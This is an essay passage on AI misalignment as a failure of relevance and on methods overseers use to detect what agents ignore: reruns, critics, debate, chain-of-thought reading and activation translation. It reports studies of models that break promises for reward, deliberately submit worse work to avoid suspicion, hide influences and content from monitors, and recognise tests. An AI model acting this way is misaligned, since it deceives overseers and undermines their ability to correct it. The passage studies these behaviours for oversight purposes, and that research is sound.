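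Cannon's proposal may have a worse problem. In the enactive view, things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. Cannon begins his paper with Russell's warning that a machine sent to fetch coffee would resist being switched off, since it couldn't then fetch the coffee. For Russell's machine, survival is only a means to that goal. For a machine built to Cannon's design, survival would be the basis of everything it valued, so the design seems unlikely to remove the danger.

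### The objection that the thesis is trivial

Any difference in values can look like a difference in relevance if we choose the right fact. Suppose an agent does something its principal objects to, and would have done the same without the objection. Then the objection is a fact that matters to the principal but made no difference to the agent. That is a relevance error by definition, whatever went on inside the agent, so we learn nothing by calling it one.

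Describing misalignment as a failure of relevance also loses something, because values include how much things matter as well as whether they do. For example, the delivery robot chooses between a 4-minute route past a sleeper and a 6-minute route that disturbs nobody. The household counts waking someone as 8 minutes of delay, but the robot counts it as 1. The robot therefore goes past the sleeper, because it counts that route as 5 minutes in total. In another building, where the quiet route takes 4.5 minutes, the same robot would choose the quiet route. The sleeper is relevant to its choice only in the second building, although its values are the same in both. The robot and the household differ in how much weight they give to waking someone, and relevance is a poor measure of that weight.

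The thesis is testable only if it also claims that the agent would behave differently if someone supplied the neglected fact, or drew attention to it, without giving an order or changing the reward. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in 40 of 100 runs, but in only 10 of 100 when a command's output includes the words "no backup exists", and that an irrelevant line of similar length makes no difference. Then roughly three-quarters of the deletions came from not taking the fact into account, and better information is a good part of the remedy. If the rate stays at 40 with the added words, that is evidence against the thesis for this agent. Showing that the fact never came up in the agent's reasoning isn't enough to support the thesis, because an agent that gives a fact no weight won't look for it either.

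### Agents that know what matters and act against it

Soares gives a reason to think a system could work out exactly what its makers intended and still have no motive to do it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for something like this in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. Normally, nobody can tell a reward-seeking model from one that shares its developers' goals, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

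So the researchers gave models false beliefs in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. They trained one copy of each snapshot on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which these roles were reversed. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, never how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. Putting the claims in the prompt would have been simpler, but the models might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

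Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish only by using it. The figures are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
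| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference was also much larger for the late snapshot in a task that tempted models to falsify regulatory reports.

In one run, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late model recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, but reasoned that the tests would then fail. It planned to make the promise and break it, called this "explicit deception", and went ahead. It's hard to think of a relevant fact it had missed.

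Højmark and colleagues tested whether later snapshots simply absorb documents better, using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. The late snapshot followed the grader more than the early one did when the documents set the grader against the users, the leadership or EU law. The snapshots differed much less when the documents set two of those other three against each other. The evidence still comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the extra training may have altered the models in unintended ways.

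Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. On one choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the cheating version shifted by 15 points and the original by 2.

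Deception requires even more judgement from an agent. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained a task's correct answers without authorisation. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do this, the model had to work out what an overseer might look at and what would seem odd. Dennett's robot R1, which missed the bomb on its own wagon, would be very bad at this kind of deception.

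### Whether the thesis survives

Someone who thinks misalignment is a failure of relevance can reply that these agents still treat the principal's interests as irrelevant when choosing what to do. The Mythos model considered what its overseers would notice, but only to decide how to hide what it had done.

The reply already weakens the thesis. A deceptive agent acts openly when its principal doesn't mind and covertly when the principal does, so the principal's objection is relevant to it. The defender has to limit the thesis to the agent's decision whether to act at all. The narrower thesis is true of an agent that gives the principal's interests no weight, but only because it restates that the agent gives them no weight. Such an agent hasn't overlooked a fact that someone could point out to it. The late o3 model, for example, had already written down what the leadership wanted.

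For an agent that gives those interests *some* weight, the reply is false. Højmark and colleagues' results don't show which kind of agent the late snapshot was. Their documents always reversed the grader's wishes and the leadership's together, so the difference shows only that the grader counted for more. The obvious next test is to change the leadership's wishes alone. That may be difficult, because in preliminary experiments with other models, the researchers found that a model taught what one authority wants tends to infer that the others want it too.

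The thesis still offers a useful question to ask about any agent, which is what facts its choice depends on. The late snapshot's choice depended largely on what the grader rewards. This also shows how Cannon's aim could succeed in the wrong way. When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of runs, so honesty had become relevant to it, but as a way to earn reward. A model like that has no obvious reason to stay honest where it expects no grader.

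### Moral rules and the frame problem

Moral philosophers also ask whether anyone could say in advance which features of a situation matter. Particularists doubt it, and Jonathan Dancy has defended an especially radical form of particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may stop counting in its favour. The humour may count only if the audience is receptive, and it may count for more if the mood is unduly sombre. Dancy credits the virtuous person with a "contentless ability" to see what matters when it matters. On this view, moral principles are "at best crutches", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*.

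Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, connect this with the trouble that rule-based theories of the mind have had with relevance. They argue that the frame problem favours the view that exceptionless general principles can't fully capture morality, and that people don't need such principles to master it. The claim about mastery seems safer. People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, but that doesn't show that grammar has no rules.

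Generalists, who defend principles, reply that sensitivity to context can itself follow rules. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour if the action is otherwise permissible, and has no weight if it isn't. Some generalists add that people can judge new cases reliably only if a limited number of considerations interact in regular ways.

Richard Holton's compromise resembles circumscription, in which logicians assumed that nothing was abnormal unless their axioms implied otherwise. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one given the facts. In both cases, the rule is short because someone still has to find out whether anything else in the situation matters.

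If the particularists are right, Soares's designers will never finish their list of dimensions, and an agent will have to learn what matters from cases, as language models largely do. That would support half of the relevance thesis. The other half requires that seeing what matters leads an agent to act well, but a skilled bully is as good as anyone at noticing what will hurt people and uses that knowledge to hurt them.

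### Whether relevance errors fade

We might expect models to overlook less as they improve, while conflicts between their goals and ours remain. If an agent breaks a vase because it didn't see it, then once it can see the vase, it will either avoid it or break it anyway, which would show that its objectives never gave the vase any weight. More capable agents would then cause fewer accidents, and a larger share of the remaining failures would be the harder cases, where goals conflict.

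Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, offer some evidence that the overlooking fades. They asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short stories, then repeated the request with an unrelated anecdote, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else added as noise. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the highest possible score. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated stories scored about 0.61, and a very small model from 2024 fell to around that level under several kinds of noise.

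This is encouraging, but the test covers only half of relevance. Kilov and colleagues added details that shouldn't matter but never changed any that should, so a model that missed the same feature both times would score well. They acknowledge that a model giving generic answers would too. They also selected the stories using a dictionary of morally charged words, which favoured the clearest examples. They had removed such words in their 2025 experiments, where several models did worse than lay people, which may partly explain why the verdicts differ. The researchers also point out that listing features on request doesn't show what an agent will do in the middle of a task.

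The o3 snapshots are weak evidence for the other half of the prediction. In the early snapshot, training on either set of documents cut promise-breaking well below its previous rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had brought honesty to mind. In the late snapshot, training on the documents in which the grader rewarded finishing left the rate about the same. Perhaps a reminder was enough early in training, but later the model needed to expect a reward for keeping its promises. Two snapshots from one run can't establish that, but we would expect this pattern if relevance errors were giving way to a conflict of goals.

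A proper test would follow a series of models, or many snapshots of one model, through two sets of tasks in which finishing the task harms the principal. In the first set, the harm depends on a fact that the agent could find but that nobody has mentioned. In the second, the agent has already stated the fact and its consequences, but finishing still serves its objective. If the prediction is right, the rate of harm should fall across the series in the first set and hold steady or rise in the second. Telling the agent the fact in the first set should also make less difference as the series progresses.

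The results would be complicated by stronger models being more likely to recognise a test and behave well for that reason, which is why Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training. People also give better models larger tasks, which involve more unstated facts. An agent that no longer overlooks the backup on a research group's server may soon be given the whole laboratory to run. Omissions could therefore become rarer on any fixed set of tasks while remaining just as common in use.

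## How overseers can check what an agent ignores

Suppose the agent that has to free 50 gigabytes deletes the only copy of the interview recordings without considering backups. Its log will accurately show the folders, their sizes and the delete command. A reader can spot a forbidden command or a false statement from the log alone, but will notice that the agent never checked for a backup only if they think of backups themselves.

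AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well we can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. When an agent ignores something, the hard part is telling whether it is functioning as intended, because a log doesn't record what the principal would have wanted it to consider.

### Changing a fact and rerunning the agent

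An overseer who suspects that an agent ignores a fact can change that fact, rerun the agent and see whether its decision changes. The test requires a copy of the agent's surroundings and enough reruns to average out chance, but it doesn't depend on anything the agent writes about itself.

The overseer has to test the agent both when the fact is true and when it is false, as in the paired tests that measure selectivity. Li and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test overstates a model's success by half the difference between how often the model acts on a requirement that is absent and how often it misses one that is present. Suppose an agent spares the recordings in 98% of runs when no backup exists, and in 60% of runs when there are two backups, although the group would then prefer to have the space. A test of only the first situation gives the agent a score of 98%. Averaging its success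 in the two situations gives (98 + 40) / 2, or 69%. The gap of 29 points is half the difference between 60 and 2.

Overseers can also use reruns to help distinguish omission, discounting and indifference, by checking how strong the evidence has to be before the decision changes. But they can vary only facts that somebody has thought of.

Anthropic used reruns to study its cybersecurity incidents, but says it trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That may be sensible for discounting, where the model often writes down its excuse for dismissing a fact. For omissions, reruns seem more trustworthy, because a fact the model never considered won't appear in its reasoning, and asking about the fact brings it to the model's attention.

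### Asking the agent

Before the agent acts, an overseer can require it to list whom its actions might affect and what it is assuming. In the server example, the list might include "I assume the group keeps a second copy." Checking ten lines is much easier than reading a thousand actions. The list can also reveal discounting, as in "the failed backup is probably an old error." An indifferent agent, if it is candid, will list the loss and go ahead anyway.

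But making the agent write the list may change what it does. Kimi K2 Thinking stopped copying test problems into its prompts once researchers made it keep reporting on the risk. That's a good reason to require such reports, but it makes the list poor evidence of what the agent would have considered without one. Lists are also easy to pad, since even a very small model can produce most of the considerations that philosophers would mention. Asking the agent what it would do if each assumption were false would be more informative, and is close to how Dennett suggested judging intelligence. The overseer can then rerun the agent with that assumption false and compare what it does with what it said it would do.

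The agent can also ask its principal. Agents that consulted their users overstepped less often, although that comparison can't show how much the asking helped. The principal can answer only the question the agent asks. An agent that hasn't thought of backups will ask "May I delete some old folders?", and someone who says yes to that might well refuse if asked "May I delete your only copy of the interviews?"

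Questioning the model after the event is less reliable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that a model may answer a follow-up question by drawing inferences it had not drawn when it acted. If the overseer asks whether the recordings had a backup, the model will think about backups, perhaps for the first time. Models may also describe their conduct too favourably. The Decoder, a news site, reports on an AISI study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, in which models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. They often acknowledged the actions but presented them as permitted. An overseer could not tell from that answer alone whether a model had misunderstood the rules or was making an excuse.

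### A second model that looks for what is missing

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge may not have considered, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

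Debate is a promising way to find omissions. A plan can leave out something vital even if every sentence in it is true. But anyone who defends the plan implicitly claims that nothing it leaves out matters, and one counterexample refutes that claim. The opponent has a reason to look for one because finding it wins the debate. In the server example, the counterexample might be that no other copy of the recordings exists, which the judge can confirm with one command.

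Irving and colleagues tested the idea with a program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. So debaters can direct a judge that sees very little to what matters, at least when everything relevant is in one picture.

A simpler method uses a model as a critic. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, including for leaving out something important. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. A critic can find what a summary omits by comparing it with the original text, but no document lists everything that matters about a server. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can detect flaws that they don't mention in their critiques.

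More recent results are mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a chain of models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one, would control a system far stronger than the first overseer. They set the gap in strength at 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player in chess would normally take about 91% of the available points. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only 10.0% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw planted in computer code. An accidental omission may be easier to find than a planted flaw, because nobody is trying to hide it.

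Anthropic's search for incidents like the one in which Mythos 5 published malicious software shows how model reviewers perform in practice. An AI-run search of about 141,000 records missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained a further incident. Anthropic found that set in August 2026 while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records for simple signs such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. By then the company knew what to look for, and internet access leaves recognisable traces. A scan can't find a model's failure to check for a backup in the same way, because forgetting a check leaves no trace like a web address.

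A reviewer may also adopt the agent's view of the facts, as Anthropic's monitor did when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. To guard against this, before showing the reviewer any of the agent's reasoning, overseers can give it the task and a description of the surroundings and have it write down what it would check. Such a reviewer is mainly useful for suggesting facts that nobody had listed. It can't show that the agent is indifferent to a fact, because that depends on what the agent does once it has accepted the fact.

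### Reading the chain of thought

An agent's written reasoning is often the best evidence of discounting, because explaining evidence away usually takes a sentence or two. It is less useful for detecting omissions. If backups don't appear in the reasoning, the agent may never have thought of them, or it may have thought of them without writing that down.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The models treated the hint as relevant in all these cases, but someone reading their reasoning would usually not have known that.

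Both models are old now, but Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar in a toy test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. When asked for a random odd number, it always gave an odd number. When its instructions also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect was sensitive to the exact prompt, so it may not be typical.

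Reading an agent's reasoning may be getting less informative. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

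One such property is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. For models that AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. If a model can do that much without writing anything, it can presumably also consider whether a folder has a backup. When its written reasoning doesn't mention the backup, that is then weaker evidence than it used to be that the model didn't consider it. However, doing mathematics is different from noticing what matters to a research group, and both times are estimates of difficulty.

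AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

These changes seem to come from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links being better at reasoning without writing out the steps to more accurate text prediction and to some changes in network design. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

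AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Deleting the wrong folder requires very little reasoning, and the command looks the same whether or not a backup exists. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes this kind of case, where monitoring can fail because the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

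### Turning internal activity into text

An overseer with access to a model's internals can try to read what the model represents but doesn't write. At each token, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers called an activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into a few paragraphs of ordinary text. The NLA sometimes produced text like "this is real" while Mythos 5 was calling the internet simulated.

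Nobody knows the correct translation of an activation, so researchers can't train a translator on examples of correct answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solved this by training two further copies of the model together:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a text z that describes it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the text z and tries to recover h.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that let the reconstructor get close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer.

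They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

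This score doesn't reward the verbaliser for writing truthful or even readable text, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to be in what the words mean.

Some NLA texts contain invented details. When Claude was completing a rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot, one NLA text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims which recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. They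 could establish this only for claims about the input, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked in this way, so applying the same rules of thumb to them means assuming that the same patterns hold.

In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had disagreed, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The texts referred to deception and to an incorrect answer only at the point where the model wrote the number, which the researchers take as a sign that it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. Another method of tracing the network's computation also supported the idea that the model had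 calculated the answer beforehand. If this is right, the model discounted the tool's result rather than overlooking it.

NLAs are better at showing that a model represented something than at showing that it didn't. In a test that tempted Claude to blackmail an engineer, the NLA texts showed less suspicion of being tested than the model's written answer did. The researchers had translated only 50 tokens from an answer thousands of tokens long, but even the texts for tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. Another NLA, trained on a later layer of a different network, missed an idea that was readable at an earlier layer. So if the texts repeatedly mention that the recordings are the only copy just before the agent deletes them, the agent probably represented that fact, but the lack of any mention would be only weak evidence that it didn't.

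Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the method takes too much compute to run on every token of a long record, because each activation requires hundreds of tokens of text. It also describes a game in which an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs still failed in most attempts, but they succeeded in 12% to 15%, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

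Anthropic is putting more effort into reading models' internal activity, partly because it is concerned that written reasoning will become less informative (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Anthropic says it tries to confirm findings from NLAs by independent methods before fully trusting them.

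### How the checks fit together

| Check | Omission | Discounting | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a fact and rerunning | Detects it, for facts someone has thought of | Detects it by strengthening the evidence | Detects it if undeniable evidence changes nothing |
| Asking the agent | May prevent it, but is weak evidence of it | Often visible in the stated assumptions | Visible only if the agent is candid |
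| Using a second model | Suggests facts that nobody listed | Possible if the reviewer judges the evidence separately | Cannot establish it |
| Reading the chain of thought | Cannot tell it from unwritten thought | Often visible | Visible only if the agent writes it down |
| Translating internal activity | Can make it unlikely, but not confirm it | Some evidence | Weak evidence |

No single check both finds an unlisted fact and shows how the agent treats it. It therefore makes sense for overseers to collect a list of facts from people and other models, then rerun the agent to find out which facts affect it.

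### An audit of the disk-space agent

Suppose the research group wants to know, before giving an agent access to the real server, how it would free 50 gigabytes. The auditors first list what the agent should consider, without looking at its output. They ask the people who made the recordings, someone who has lost data before, and a second model that has seen only the task and the list of folders. This might give eight facts that should matter, such as whether another copy exists, whether the funder requires the originals, whether there is an audit soon and whether the interviewees could be interviewed again. The auditors add two facts that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the folder's icon, to check whether the agent treats irrelevant facts as relevant.

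They then build a copy of the server with dummy files. The copy needs enough unneeded files elsewhere for the agent to free the space without touching the recordings. Otherwise, the test would only show that the agent completes its task. They put each fact in the output of some command rather than in the user's request, where it might sound like an order.

The auditors set all ten facts at random in each of 1,000 runs, because varying one fact at a time would miss facts that matter only in combination, such as the audit date and the funder's rule. Each fact is then true in about 500 runs, which is enough to measure its effect on the deletion rate to within about 6 percentage points. Each of the 45 pairs of facts occurs in all four combinations of true and false, with about 250 runs of each. At the usual 5% significance threshold, two or three of the 45 pairs will seem to matter by chance,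 so the auditors have to confirm any surprising result with new runs.

Next they investigate the backup, which matters most, by running each of five versions 100 times. The figures here are the percentages of runs in which the agent deletes the recordings. They are invented, but they show the kind of pattern that would point to each error.

| What the agent sees | Omission | Discounting | Indifference | General caution |
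|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about backups unless it looks | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| A note about the folder's icon | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| A log entry showing that the last backup failed | 10 | 55 | 60 | 2 |
| Confirmation that no other copy exists | 5 | 5 | 60 | 2 |
| Confirmation that two other copies exist | 65 | 65 | 60 | 2 |

With 100 runs, each percentage is accurate to within about 10 points. With seven runs, the margin would be about 37 points, and the omission and discounting columns would be hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues used seven runs per version but averaged over 100 scenarios. Their design is better for judging an agent in general, because an agent that is careful about backups may be careless about consent forms.

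The auditors should also count how often the agent looks for a backup when nothing prompts it to. An agent that gives weight to the recordings has a reason to look. If it seldom looks, but spares the folder whenever it learns there is no other copy, it needs a routine check before every deletion. If it seldom looks and learning this doesn't change what it does, that check won't help.

The pattern in the discounting column could also mean that the agent gives the recordings some weight but too little, as Mythos 5 seems to have done with outsiders. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditors can have the backup system report a definite risk, such as a 40% chance that the only other copy is unreadable. If the agent deletes the folder anyway, it is giving the loss too little weight. If it spares the folder at a stated risk of 40% but deletes it after reading the log entry, the auditors can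 show only the entry to separate instances of the same model. If those instances put the risk at 40% or more, the agent has discounted the risk.

Even if the agent never deletes the recordings in 100 runs, its true deletion rate could be as high as about 3%, since an agent with that rate would complete 100 runs without a deletion about 5% of the time. At a 3% rate, an agent doing this job on thousands of servers would destroy a lot of recordings.

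### What overseers fail to see

Auditors have their own objectives, which affect what they notice. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in Our Midst*, asked people to watch a film of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Someone in a gorilla suit walked through the players, and about half of the viewers didn't notice, a failure psychologists call inattentional blindness. People counting passes by the team in black noticed the black gorilla more often than people counting for the team in white, so what they were looking for affected what else they saw.

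Even experts can miss things they aren't looking for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists (83%) missed it. Eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. This suggests that giving someone more time to review an agent's log may not help if they are searching for the wrong thing. A monitor told to look for sabotage might miss a careless deletion in the same way. Having one reviewer who isn't looking for anything in particular would probably help, although the experiment didn't test that.

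Anthropic reports that, before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's limits. It has since added such a test, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

To estimate how many relevant facts they both missed, two reviewers can borrow a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer lists 12 facts that the agent should have considered, another lists 10, and 6 facts are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's facts. If the two worked independently, the second probably found about half of all the relevant facts, so there are about 20 in total. Together they listed 16, so about 4 are still missing.

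Now suppose the reviewers are two copies of one model and 9 facts are on both lists. The calculation gives 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13, which is also the number of different facts on the two lists combined. This suggests that the review is complete, but the lists may overlap only because copies of one model tend to list the same facts. For the same reason, a monitor trained much like the agent is likely to miss what the agent missed. Reviewers with different training, or people who know the research group, make the estimate more trustworthy.

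### Agents that suspect a test

An audit is also less informative if the agent suspects it is being audited. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

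Models don't always write such suspicions down. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, Anthropic found signs of suspicion in the NLA texts 16% of the time, although the model never expressed it. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these figures are useful for comparing situations but don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. In their sample of real programming work, the method flagged 4% of the records, which turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

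Suspicion could distort the disk-space audit, because a dummy server may look fake. An agent might spare the recordings because it cares about them, or because it has guessed that somebody is watching. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic, and signs of suspicion stayed the same or declined in every test. The auditors could likewise make their server more convincing and see whether the deletion rate rises. If it does, the original audit made the agent look safer than it is.

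Records of real work largely avoid this problem, since the agent had much less reason to suspect a test. But auditors can't vary the facts of a past case unless they rebuild it and rerun the agent, which may make the agent suspect a test.
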